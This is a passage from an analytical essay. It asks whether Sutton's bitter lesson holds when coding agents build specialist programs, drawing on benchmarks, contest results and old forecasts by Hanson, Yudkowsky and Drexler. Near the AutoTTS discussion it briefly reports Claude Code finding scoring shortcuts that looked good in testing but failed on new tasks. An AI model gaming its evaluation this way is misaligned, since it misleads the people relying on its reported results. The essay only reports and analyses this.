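One reply is that inherited knowledge saves an enormous amount of computation. Andrew Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, estimates that learning everything from scratch could take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, counting the neural activity of every organism in our evolutionary history. Training a current model takes around 10²⁶. The larger number is a poor guide to how much computation Sutton's approach would need, since evolution was not directed at producing intelligence and AlphaZero learned chess without repeating it. Still, starting from human text clearly takes much less computation than starting from nothing. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar point in a post republished by MarketNews, where he called pretraining "our crappy evolution". He regards it as a practical first step before reinforcement learning,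 and still thinks the bitter lesson is correct as an ideal.

A second reply is that training is a general method whatever its data contains, since the same procedure learns from text about chess, medicine and plumbing. Sutton's essay was about researchers' time, and people outside AI wrote most of the text. This reply is stronger against the essay than against Sutton's current view, because a general method should also keep improving with more computation, and he expects the supply of text to limit that improvement. Trask responds that leading models have trained on perhaps 200 terabytes, while the world has digitised about 180 zettabytes, roughly a billion times more. But much of that must be video, copies and machine logs, and most of the valuable part is private.

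Sutton's complaint about goals also has less force for a coding agent than for a chatbot. In a build loop, the score defines success, and the agent can find out that a change it expected to help didn't. The model's weights stay fixed, which Sutton considers a fatal limitation, but the program and the record of experiments change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, accuses Sutton of a kind of essentialism, in which language models can never do something because they lack some property, even when people point to them doing it.

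Rogers argues that a system can't avoid depending on human knowledge when that knowledge is a large part of what it models, but doesn't extend the argument to systems that model only physics or abstract logic. A controller for a falling liquid film can get its most important fact, the delay, from a simulator, but a program that has to follow human customs can't get those customs from one.

### Taking sources away

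Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, varied all three sources in one experiment. For each of 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes, they further trained three small open models until the models rarely revealed any knowledge of that algorithm. The models then tried to solve programming problems that called for the missing algorithm, with 128 attempts for each algorithm at each level of hints. Before this treatment, the two models trained to reason at length could solve almost all the problems.

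Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any of the three models without hints. Instructions and feedback affected recovery differently for one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

| Help given to Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Successful attempts | Algorithms recovered at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No hints, no diagnosis of failures | 20.5% | 10 of 20 |
| No hints, its own diagnosis of failures | 30.1% | 10 of 20 |
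| No hints, a stronger model's diagnosis | 36.6% | 10 of 20 |
| General hint, its own diagnosis | 38.8% | 13 of 20 |
| Step-by-step hint, its own diagnosis | 72.5% | 20 of 20 |

Feedback helped the model succeed more often with algorithms it could already find, but didn't help it find new ones. Detailed instructions made up for most of what it had lost. In this experiment, then, inherited knowledge and instructions determined which algorithms the model could build.

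The result may not carry over to a coding agent tuning a controller. A solution here either passed all its tests in time or failed, whereas a flow simulator gives a slightly better rule a higher score, so an agent can improve step by step. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Much stronger systems have gone well beyond what people had written down. For example, about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

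Zhao and colleagues ran a milder test on models of up to 31 billion parameters. They only stopped the models from writing the algorithm's name and erased nothing, yet the success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points. A coding agent that picks a textbook method without prompting is therefore probably recalling it more often than deriving it.

### Programs that cooperate with strangers

If several agents work separately and their programs still coordinate, the coordination must come from something the agents share. Chirra and colleagues tested this through zero-shot coordination, cooperation with a partner one has never trained with. Networks that learn by playing with copies of themselves tend to be bad at it, because each training run settles on its own arbitrary conventions. In one Overcooked V2 layout, such networks averaged 145 points with their own copies and −81 with networks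 from other runs.

The researchers ran each coding agent six times per game, for up to two hours each time, in separate sessions with differently worded prompts. The agent had no access to the internet, the simulator's source code or the other runs, and the researchers gave it no strategies. Its official feedback came only from games between copies of its own program. Afterwards, the researchers paired programs from different runs for 1,024 games per pairing, with no language model running during play.

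They also removed feedback by asking Astra to write a program in a single response, with no chance to test it. The table shows average scores with partners from other runs of the same method. The first column of scores gives the best of six methods for training networks.

| Overcooked V2 layout | Best trained networks | Astra, single response | Astra, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 151 | 191 |
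| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 186 | 211 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | 46 | 132 | 137 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 83 | 138 | 150 |
| Test-time, simple | 7 | 119 | 155 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 185 | 177 |

The untested programs' total score across the six layouts was 89% of the refined programs' total. Feedback mattered more in Yokai, a game about grouping cards by hidden colours, where it raised Astra's score from 5.7 to 7.3 in one version. The 89% does not measure inherited human knowledge, because Astra could also reason from the rules it was given, and much of the right strategy follows from them. In Demo Cook, for example, only one player can see the order, so that player has to start the dish.

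Memory of the benchmark explains little of this. When the researchers quizzed the models on Overcooked V2, Astra could not name any of the six layouts or describe how to coordinate in them, and its quiz score was 0.10 out of 1. Fable named all six and scored 0.66. Yet each model's programs did better than the other's in three layouts. On two layouts that the researchers invented, Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 with partners from other runs, while networks trained by self-play scored 31 and 36.

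Broader shared priors are harder to rule out, because runs of one model share the same training and may agree on what a stranger would find natural. Programs written by Astra and Fable also worked well together, but OpenAI and Anthropic probably train on much of the same text, so this result is only partly independent evidence.

The best evidence that shared priors aren't the whole explanation comes from telling the same models to maximise their score with their own copies. The stronger models then had a larger gap between their scores with copies and with strangers. If similar training were enough to make programs compatible, these programs should have worked well together too. The instruction to expect a stranger therefore explains some of the compatibility, as does the ability of programs like Astra's Bayesian signaller to learn a partner's habits during play. Shared priors probably explain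 part of the remaining agreement. Chirra and colleagues don't try to measure how much, and note that people also rely on shared understanding when they cooperate with strangers. Pairing programs written by models trained on different bodies of text would be a better test.

Inherited human knowledge shows most clearly in Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other limited hints. The best networks trained by self-play score over 24 out of 25 with partners from other training runs. But with a bot that follows conventions written by human players, no trained baseline averaged more than 5.6. Fable's programs averaged 14.9 with the same bot, although nobody had told Fable the bot's conventions. When the researchers supplied the conventions, the average rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself. The models could already answer most questions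 about the conventions from memory, so some of that gain may have come from learning which conventions to expect.

The researchers then trained a network by self-play, rewarding it for choosing the same moves as one of Astra's convention-following programs. The network averaged 22.0 with the bot. With partners from other runs it averaged 24.1, compared with 21.1 for Astra's programs. The network learned human players' conventions through a program that a coding agent wrote, and it gained the extra three points through self-play.

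## Whether stronger general models build better specialists

Sutton's argument is about methods, so when a machine does the engineering, the argument should apply to the builder, meaning the general model or coding agent that makes a specialist system. If it does, stronger builders should make better specialists, and so should more computation used in building. Any structure that people design around the builder, such as a fixed procedure for searching through programs, should become less useful as builders improve. Each of these predictions could fail even if the others hold. A strong builder might stop producing new ideas early and gain nothing from more attempts, or more attempts might help only inside a procedure that people had designed carefully.

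### Builder strength

Every year Tsinghua University holds a contest in which entrants write programs to play a new game against one another. In October 2026 researchers there turned 12 of these games into a benchmark called AAArena, which they describe in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* The opponents are 1,920 programs that human entrants submitted.

An agent receives the rules, the leaderboard and the 40th-ranked human program to study. It writes its own program and improves it on a fixed budget. It can play 128 small matches against opponents it chooses, which return detailed replays. It can also enter its program 16 times against the whole pool, which returns a rating and a rank. The best-rated version counts as the result, and a run stops when a version ranks first. The researchers ran each configuration three times per game and took the median.

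The ratings use the Elo system from chess. A program rated *r* should score, on average,

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*s* − *r*)/400))

against an opponent rated *s*, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 400 points therefore means scoring about 0.91 per game. The benchmark assigns the rating at which a program's expected total matches its actual one. First place means the highest rating against this pool, so a program can take it without beating the best human program head to head.

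The researchers tested seven models, running Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and the other six in Codex. The table gives their ranks. The researchers also rewrote every game's rules in one formal language, and "rule size" is the number of nodes in the syntax tree of those rules. Chess has 1,551 nodes.

| Game | Rule size | Human programs | Opus 5.5 | GPT6-sol | GLM-5.3 | Qwen 3.8 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | LongCat 2.0 |
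|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 1,127 | 44 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| SnakeGo | 1,538 | 141 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Rollman | 1,539 | 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 1,823 | 112 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| AntWar | 2,160 | 114 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| LostSpace | 2,297 | 111 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 77 |
| AquaWar | 2,531 | 170 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33 |
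| Generals | 2,683 | 197 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 10 | 17 | 23 | 58 |
| Dorado | 4,241 | 323 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 16 | 3 | 156 |
| Miracle | 4,391 | 253 | 6 | 20 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 24 | 18 |
| LOTA | 4,513 | 200 | 15 | 22 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 22 | 74 |
| AntWar2 | 6,368 | 191 | 5 | 34 | 9 | 6 | 19 | 25 | 31 |

Opus 5.5 topped six of the twelve ladders, and no configuration topped the other six. Agents took first place in five of the six games with the shortest rules but in only one of the six with the longest. The researchers suggest that agents have trouble turning long rules into a good strategy. But the games with longer rules also have more human programs to beat, between 170 and 323 each, compared with between 44 and 141 for the games with shorter rules. Coming first is harder against more programs, even if the rules are equally easy to understand, so the benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

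Opus 5.5's lead may be partly due to Claude Code, which no other model used. But the six models in Codex shared a harness, and their first-place finishes still ranged from one to four. In Dorado, GLM-5.3 came second and LongCat 2.0 came 156th. So the choice of builder clearly matters. A single measure of strength may not explain the results, though, because GPT6-sol and GLM-5.3 topped the same four ladders but finished 34th and ninth, respectively, in AntWar2.

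In *SimpleEvol*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that stronger language models tended to write better rules for optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. They measured the strength of ten models independently of this task, using four public benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and coding. For each model, they divided each score by the weakest model's score and took the geometric mean of the four ratios. The trend appeared in all four search procedures they tested, although individual models often departed from it. The strongest model was GPT-5-mini, so the study provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

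A stronger general model can also make a better specialist by teaching it. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra on worked solutions that another model had written, then tested it on the six problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest. With one attempt per problem, the student earned 50.7% of the points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the teacher and 59.4% when GLM-5.2 was. The teachers scored 55.3% and 66.0%, respectively. The better teacher produced the better student, though neither student matched its teacher, and two teachers are a small sample.

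The AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest for human programmers, has a heuristic division in which entrants write a program for one open-ended optimisation task. An OpenAI model came second in 2025. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won easily in July 2026, although the organisers had picked a problem meant to favour people. The 2025 winner, Przemysław Dębiak, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score. The tasks differ from year to year, so the comparison is rough, but a year of progress in general models took OpenAI from a close defeat to a clear win at building narrow programs.

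The researchers sorted the code of the 84 best AAArena programs by type. On average, 79% of the decision code consisted of fixed rules and hand-weighted scores, and 13% was search over maps or graphs. Code that simulated future moves made up more than a tenth of the total in only seven programs. Opus 5.5 relied least on plain rules, at 47% of its decision code, while the other models ranged from 58% to 65%. Programs with fewer plain rules tended to rate somewhat higher, but the correlation averaged only 0.35 across the games, and the sorting was automatic and approximate. This is at most a hint that better builders put more general methods inside the specialists they write.

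### Computation spent on building

GLM-5.3's work on Dorado illustrates what repeated attempts can achieve. In this game, each player recruits heroes, mines gold and attacks the other's base. The agent's first programs ranked around 40th. Several heroes at one mine bring in no more gold than the best miner alone, so the agent spread them out and tracked when each mine opened, which took it to 14th. Spending its upgrades on two heroes instead of many took it to third, and a more cautious rule for counterattacks took it to second. However, a roster of four heroes dropped one version to 46th, and the agent went back to its best program before trying anything else.

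More attempts helped much less once progress had stalled. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 three times the usual number of matches on four games in which it had done badly. It stayed 17th in Generals and 22nd in LOTA, rose from 26th to 19th in Miracle, and rose from ninth to sixth in AntWar2. Qwen 3.8, using the same harness and the usual number of matches, ranked at least as high as GLM-5.3 did with the larger budget in every game except LOTA. Changing the model therefore helped about as much as tripling the number of matches, and usually more.

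Even the improvement in Miracle may be luck. In a later experiment on feedback, GLM-5.3 played Miracle again with the ordinary budget and apparently the same settings as in the main test, and it finished 15th, better than the run with three times the budget. Separate runs by the same builder evidently differ a lot, and the tripled-budget test extended only one run per game.

The same problem affects the test of other players' replays. The researchers suspected that an agent stuck on a plateau might learn more from watching others than from watching itself, so they had GLM-5.3 study matches between human programs instead of its own, while still giving it ratings for its own program. With these replays it placed first in Pacman, 19th in AntWar and 15th in Miracle, compared with first, fifth and 26th with its own replays. The researchers treat Miracle as the clearest sign that outside experience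 can break a plateau, but the other run with its own replays also came 15th. Other players' matches are therefore a usable source of experience, but these results don't show that they are better than the agent's own.

How much an agent learns from each attempt seems to matter more than the number of attempts. When GLM-5.3 was told only whether it had won its small matches, it finished 11th in Pacman, 22nd in AntWar and 23rd in Miracle. With full replays, it finished first, ninth and 15th respectively. Ficek and colleagues saw a similar pattern in programming contests. The International Olympiad in Informatics gives points for each part of a problem a program solves, and their system's average score there rose from 344 to 502 over five rounds of attempts. The International Collegiate Programming Contest marks each problem only as solved or unsolved, and the same system improved from 9.0 problems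 to 9.6 in two rounds, then stopped improving.

Models that used more tokens didn't reliably do better either. GPT6-sol topped four ladders with 260 million tokens in total, while Qwen 3.8 topped three with 1.45 billion. Because this compares different models, each might still have done better with more tokens.

Computation can also go into changing the builder's weights. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters to write machine-learning programs. It beat an agent running on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight of 12 tasks. When the Claude agent worked on one task for days, its best solution improved only slightly, while the small model kept improving as it trained. The researchers chose tasks on which the small model could already produce a valid entry,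 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the result doesn't show that a small trained builder would beat an agent running on a current large model. It does suggest that a builder may plateau because its weights are fixed, in which case further training would help more than further attempts.

The prediction about computation is only partly right. Extra computation improves specialists as long as the builder can learn something new from each attempt, and much of the benefit seems to come early.

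### Human-designed structure around the builder

Zhu and colleagues tested whether such structure still helps. Most systems in which language models write optimisation rules use a human-designed evolutionary search. The search keeps a population of rules and decides when the model should combine two, when it should alter one, and which survive. SimpleEvol drops most of this. The model is given the task and a record of its earlier attempts, writes a new rule, and gets the result. Every few rounds it condenses the record into notes.

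To measure how much human design a procedure contains, the researchers use an index,

AHI = *M* + *K* + log₁₀(1 + *Q*)

where *M* counts the separate components that decide what the model works on next, *K* counts the different kinds of request the procedure makes to the model, and *Q* is the number of calls to the model. EoH, one of the evolutionary systems, has two such components, four kinds of request and 828 calls, which gives 2 + 4 + 2.9 = 8.9. SimpleEvol scores 6.0.

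They then measure how much each procedure gains from a stronger model by fitting a straight line to its performance against *I*(*m*) for the ten models. A steeper line means a larger gain. They define performance as one divided by the average gap, which is the average percentage by which the solutions fall short of a reference solution.

| Procedure | Human-design index | Slope, shortest tour | Slope, delivery routes |
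|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |

On both problems, the less human design a procedure contains, the more steeply its performance rises with the strength of the model. The bitter lesson predicts this, but the performance measure, which is the reciprocal of the gap, exaggerates the effect. Suppose a stronger model halves the gap in two procedures. If the first goes from 20% to 10%, its performance rises from 5 to 10. If the second goes from 10% to 5%, its performance rises from 10 to 20, which is twice the slope for the same proportional gain. A procedure that does better with every model will therefore seem to make better use of strong ones.

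This effect accounts for a good part of SimpleEvol's advantage over FunSearch but not its advantage over ReEvo. With GPT-5-mini, ReEvo's average gap on the tour problem was about 1.5 times SimpleEvol's, while SimpleEvol's slope was 2.7 times as steep as ReEvo's. SimpleEvol also ranked first more often among the stronger models than among the weaker ones, especially on delivery routes, and rankings don't depend on how the gap is scaled. So the trend is probably real, but the evidence comes from only a handful of procedures and uses an index that SimpleEvol's designers invented.

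SimpleEvol still has some built-in structure, and its results depend on it. When the model was no longer shown its best rule so far, the gap on small delivery problems rose from 3.1% to 11.5%. Without the condensed notes, it rose to 7.4%. This test used GPT-4.1-nano, a weak model, and a stronger one might have kept track of its best rule without help. People also designed the solvers that use these rules. For the tour problem, the model could only write a rule for choosing the next city, and with GPT-5-mini the resulting tours were still 5% to 9% longer than those of LKH-3, an established solver that people wrote.

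Structure can also be valuable without people designing it. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code write harnesses for other models. Claude Code could search a folder containing the code, scores and full logs of every earlier attempt. The researchers gave it no rule for choosing which attempt to improve next, so that the method would get better as coding agents did. They say the approach became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents had improved greatly.

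When a model had to sort three sets of texts into categories, the best machine-written harness reached 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for the best human-designed one. The machine-written harness also showed the model less than a quarter as much extra text. When Claude Code could read the logs, its typical harness reached 50.0% on the texts used for the search, compared with 34.6% when Claude Code saw only code and scores. Giving it summaries instead of the full logs hardly helped.

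The margin is smaller on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long computer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 58.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, a well-known hand-built harness, and 76.4% in the machine-written harness. Another hand-built harness, ForgeCode, scored higher, at 81.8%, though Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its published code. Their search started from two hand-built harnesses, including Terminus-KIRA, and they tested the result on the same tasks they had used in the search. The agent therefore improved slightly on good human work rather than building a better harness from scratch.

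These figures also go against the idea that harnesses matter less as models improve. Moving from Claude Code to the machine-written harness raised Opus 4.6's score by 18 percentage points, but raised the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5's by only 10, from 27.5% to 37.6%. In the test of Claude Code with the newer Opus 5, described earlier, changes to the harness made almost no difference, but that test varied the details of one harness on other tasks, so the two findings are compatible. Lee and colleagues' results do support a narrower prediction, that machines will take over the design of harnesses.

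An experiment called AutoTTS suggests that human-built test environments and constraints may outlast human-written rules. A model that tries a hard problem many times needs a rule for when to start a new attempt, continue one or give up on it, and people have normally written that rule. According to The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms*, Claude Code found a better one in 160 minutes for about $40. It matched the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers while using about 70% fewer tokens. But people had built the simulated environment in which Claude Code tested its rules, and they had required each rule to have a single main setting that determined all its other thresholds. Without that requirement, Claude Code found shortcuts that saved computation in testing but lost accuracy on new tasks.

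A fixed search procedure determines how the builder looks for a solution, and stronger builders can increasingly choose their own procedure. A requirement like the one in AutoTTS limits what can count as success, as did Vulcan's restrictions on caching rules. Such limits won't necessarily become less useful as builders improve, because stronger builders are also better at finding flaws in how solutions are scored.

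### Hand-designed strategies in programming contests

The clearest record of a general model outperforming a system with hand-designed strategies comes from programming contests. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems: o1, a general reasoning model; o1-ioi, a version of o1 with further training on programming and a hand-designed strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI); and o3, a later general model.

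The strategy for o1-ioi was elaborate. The team had the model write 10,000 programs for each separately scored part of a problem. The model also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on them. It ranked the groups with a learned score and with penalties that the team had tuned on past contests. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, taking the parts in turn, starting with the hardest.

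The extra training raised o1's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 1673 to 1807, and the full strategy raised it to 2214. At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, compared with an estimated 156 if it had picked its submissions at random.

Then o3 reached 2724 on Codeforces with no such strategy. On the same IOI problems it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The team had it write about a thousand programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had also developed on its own a technique that resembled part of the old strategy: it checked the answers of its fast program against those of a slow, simple one that was certainly correct.

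The comparison between o1 and o3 supports Sutton's prediction, with some reservations. o3 had much more training than o1, so the comparison shows only that a better model could do without the strategy, not that dropping it helped. OpenAI doesn't report a score for o3 with the old strategy added. It also tested o3 after the contest, though on problems newer than the model's training data.

Since then OpenAI has kept using little structure. Its system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC finals, and OpenAI said it used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", as VentureBeat reported. In July 2026 an OpenAI system won the algorithm division at AtCoder. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes no elaborate strategy, only a model with a small harness for using more computation. The system solved all five problems and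 scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300.

Other teams still design strategies by hand, often to get more out of models weaker than OpenAI's. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) took gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI by grouping and ranking its programs much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi. Sakana AI won an AtCoder optimisation contest against 804 people with an agent that uses a lot of computation across several leading models.

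The strongest evidence for specialisation now comes from the 2026 IOI. Ficek and colleagues entered their specially trained model unofficially, under the contestants' time and submission limits, and it scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. They used up to 760 graphics processors and a procedure that repeatedly wrote programs, submitted a varied selection and used the scores to guide the next round, so hand-designed structure is still in use at the top of this field.

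Their procedure is simpler than the strategy for o1-ioi, however, because it shows the model the whole problem and lets it choose which part to work on. Their changes for the contest also added little. Their standard procedure later averaged 521.7 on the same problems, with runs from 495.0 to 545.8, a range that includes the live score. GLM-5.2, a general model, had scored higher than their specialised model on the previous year's problems when each had a single attempt. Running GLM-5.2 in the same procedure would show whether the special training was needed.

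### How long a specialist stays ahead

A specialist can beat the best general model of its day and lose to the next one. Specialisation added 541 points to o1's Codeforces rating, but the next general model scored 1,051 points higher than o1. A specialist stops improving when its builder stops working on it, so it stays ahead only until general models have improved by more than its original lead. Where general models improve quickly, even a large lead may last less than a year.

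The lead can last much longer if the task has a maximum score. Weng's Breakout program already reaches it, so a later model can match the program but can't beat it. A specialist can also remain useful after a general model overtakes it, if the specialist is much cheaper to run or has to decide very quickly, as the caching rules do.

When a specialist falls behind, its owner can have the newer model build another. Better general models are therefore more likely to make a particular specialist obsolete than to end the practice of building specialists. The knowledge in the old program loses its value, but the next builder can reuse its tests, scoring script and record of failed ideas. By contrast, a company replacing an expert system in the 1980s would have had to interview its experts again.

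There is little direct evidence on how quickly explicit specialists go out of date. AAArena, SimpleEvol and Meta-Harness don't test an old machine-built specialist against a later general model doing the same job directly. OpenAI's comparison comes closer, but o1-ioi was a trained model with a strategy around it, not a finished program that could run alone. The AutoHarness study gives partial evidence, because the programs that Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote still scored slightly higher than the later Gemini-3-Flash did when it played directly. A proper test would keep a set of finished specialists, have each new general model attempt their tasks both directly and by building a replacement, and record the score and cost each time. AAArena would be a good place to start, because its human opponents and their ratings stay fixed.

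## What earlier forecasts assumed about specialised and general AI

Forecasters were arguing about specialised and general AI long before coding agents existed. On a mailing list in September 1998, the economist Robin Hanson reasoned that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was plainly untrue, Hanson concluded that lots of little insights matter and that people need years to accumulate them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed, and in *Re: Singularity* (1998) cited new research that challenged the idea that evolution works through many tiny mutations.

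What has happened since is a rough test of these views and several later ones. Broad models came first, and they now build narrow systems.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the point at length on a blog in late 2008, and their posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky predicted that at some point a single AI system would become far more capable than anything else around, within weeks or even hours. He distinguished what a mind knows from the algorithms that let it acquire and use knowledge, and thought people underrate the algorithms because they can't observe their own. He thought projects that wrote knowledge in by hand had built only "a tape recorder playing back human words".

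One of his examples comes close to describing a coding agent. If someone asks a sufficiently advanced AI for a chess program, it will draw on what it knows about chess and programming, much as a human programmer would, and will be no different afterwards. But suppose someone asks for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and the AI relies on such a method itself. It can then install the improvement in its own code and do the next job better. Yudkowsky compared this with reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who spends the interest has received *y* = *mt* after time *t*. Someone who reinvests it gets growth in proportion to what has already built up, so that

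d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives *y* = *e*ᵐᵗ

He didn't think such equations could describe a real self-improving AI. They only showed why past trends might not continue once the feedback began.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve one another and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out to use its tools to build better ones and demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced hardly anything. Hanson thought this was because tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

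He thought the same was true of minds, so he defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand until a program knew enough to learn by reading and asking questions. Lenat had drawn this lesson from his earlier program Eurisko, which Yudkowsky admired for its general design.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what determines whether one competitor pulls far ahead. Hanson listed factors such as how much quality depends on a few crucial choices and how easily rivals can copy one another. Yudkowsky accepted these and added how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He gave this feedback much more weight than Hanson did, so he expected one system to win. Hanson expected information to leak and progress to stay spread out.

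In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a later summary, Hanson (2011) predicted that superintelligent systems would get their abilities mainly from vast content and computation, and only slightly from new architecture. He also observed that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. Sutton made a similar argument eight years later, but Hanson was also sympathetic to Cyc, the largest knowledge-engineering project.

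Language models support Hanson's belief that content matters, but not his guess about its form. He expected AI systems to use Cyc's tidy statements well before they could use ordinary human writing. Instead, language models learned from books, web pages and code through a general training procedure, and hardly anyone needed Cyc. Yudkowsky had objected that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, because it lacks the algorithms to use the fact. A library is likewise of no use without an algorithm that can learn from it, so the success of language models supports him too.

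Some of the evidence can support either Yudkowsky or Hanson, depending on how one describes it. The transformer, the network design behind these models, rests on a fairly simple idea that helped in almost every domain, so it seems like one of the big insights Yudkowsky had in mind. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which seems closer to Hanson's view. Other people attribute most of that improvement to extra computation.

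Hanson has been closer so far on speed and concentration. The seven models that built game-playing programs for AAArena came from seven companies, and each topped at least one ladder. AI now does a growing share of AI research, but no company has left all the others behind within weeks. Hanson's view also suggests that developers would reuse one another's accumulated content. They do train models on other models' answers, but they mostly train each new model afresh, as Yudkowsky's view suggests. Machine-built specialists might make reuse more common, because anyone can copy a file of rules, while extracting one skill from a trained network is difficult.

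The narrow systems are weak evidence about Yudkowsky's main prediction. Codex's Breakout program is like the chess program in his example, because writing it left Codex unchanged. A narrow system would create the feedback he described only if it improved how general models are trained or run. The rule that Claude Code found for dividing computation among attempts at a problem is a small step in that direction, since a coding agent could in principle use it too.

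In a later discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view that larger models would keep improving. He still doubted that developers could get human-equivalent performance by straightforwardly extending the same design to 300 trillion parameters. Later models don't settle whether he was right, because their developers also added reinforcement learning and extended reasoning.

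### Drexler's specialised services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected general ability to come from many systems together. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) assumed that advances in AI would gradually automate all human tasks, including those that make up AI research. Specialised tools could each take over part of that research, such as designing or testing networks, so progress could become very fast without any single agent rewriting itself. AI would provide a growing range of services, such as translation and engineering design, including the development of new services. In slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he wrote, "Automated service development is general intelligence".

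Drexler assumed that specialists have lasting advantages. Companies divide work among chemists, accountants and engineers because most of what each needs to know is of little use to the others, and he thought the same would hold for machines. Even within a network trained only to translate, one part learned to send fragments of sentences to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands, and these came to specialise in different features of language without anyone assigning them. He expected diminishing returns from extending one system to all human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean.

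Drexler pictured all possible tasks as a space and services as tiles that cover it. A narrow service is a small tile, while a service that develops other services is a large tile that responds slowly at first and needs a fuller description of the task. The second kind describes a coding agent well, and its slow start corresponds to the work of building a specialist. Drexler also saw no reason for a finished translation system to contain the machinery that developed it, and Weng's Breakout program likewise doesn't contain Codex. He expected people to go on defining what automated searches should look for, as researchers still do when they supply a simulator and a scoring script.

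But the AI that builds narrow systems turned out to be general. In 2019 Drexler pointed out that separate networks recognised faces, played Go and translated French, and that it would be surprising if one design were best for all three. A month after his report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. By 2026 a single model could translate French, write a program to play a board game and control a simulated fluid. Drexler's list of promising uses for neural networks in programming included adapting existing code and helping programmers complete a line, which now looks very modest.

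Four years later, Drexler acknowledged that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He conceded that they weakened, though not decisively, his argument that general agents would be more complicated to build than services. He also accepted that such agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. But he maintained that his model fitted events well, because developers were adapting general models to particular jobs, and so generality was making specialisation easier.

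That defence is reasonable but incomplete. A framework that defines general intelligence as the ability to develop services fits both a world of small specialised tools and a world in which one general model builds everything. Those worlds call for different forecasts. Someone who took Drexler's premise seriously in 2019 would have watched the progress of specialised systems and paid too little attention to GPT-2.

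### Gwern on tools and agents

Drexler saw no compelling reason to build general agents that improve themselves. The essayist Gwern Branwen thought competition would favour agents over anything less autonomous. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses Holden Karnofsky's distinction, in which a tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, while an agent carries the action out itself. This differs from the distinction between specialists and generalists. Weng's Breakout program is narrow but acts on its own, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but remains a tool.

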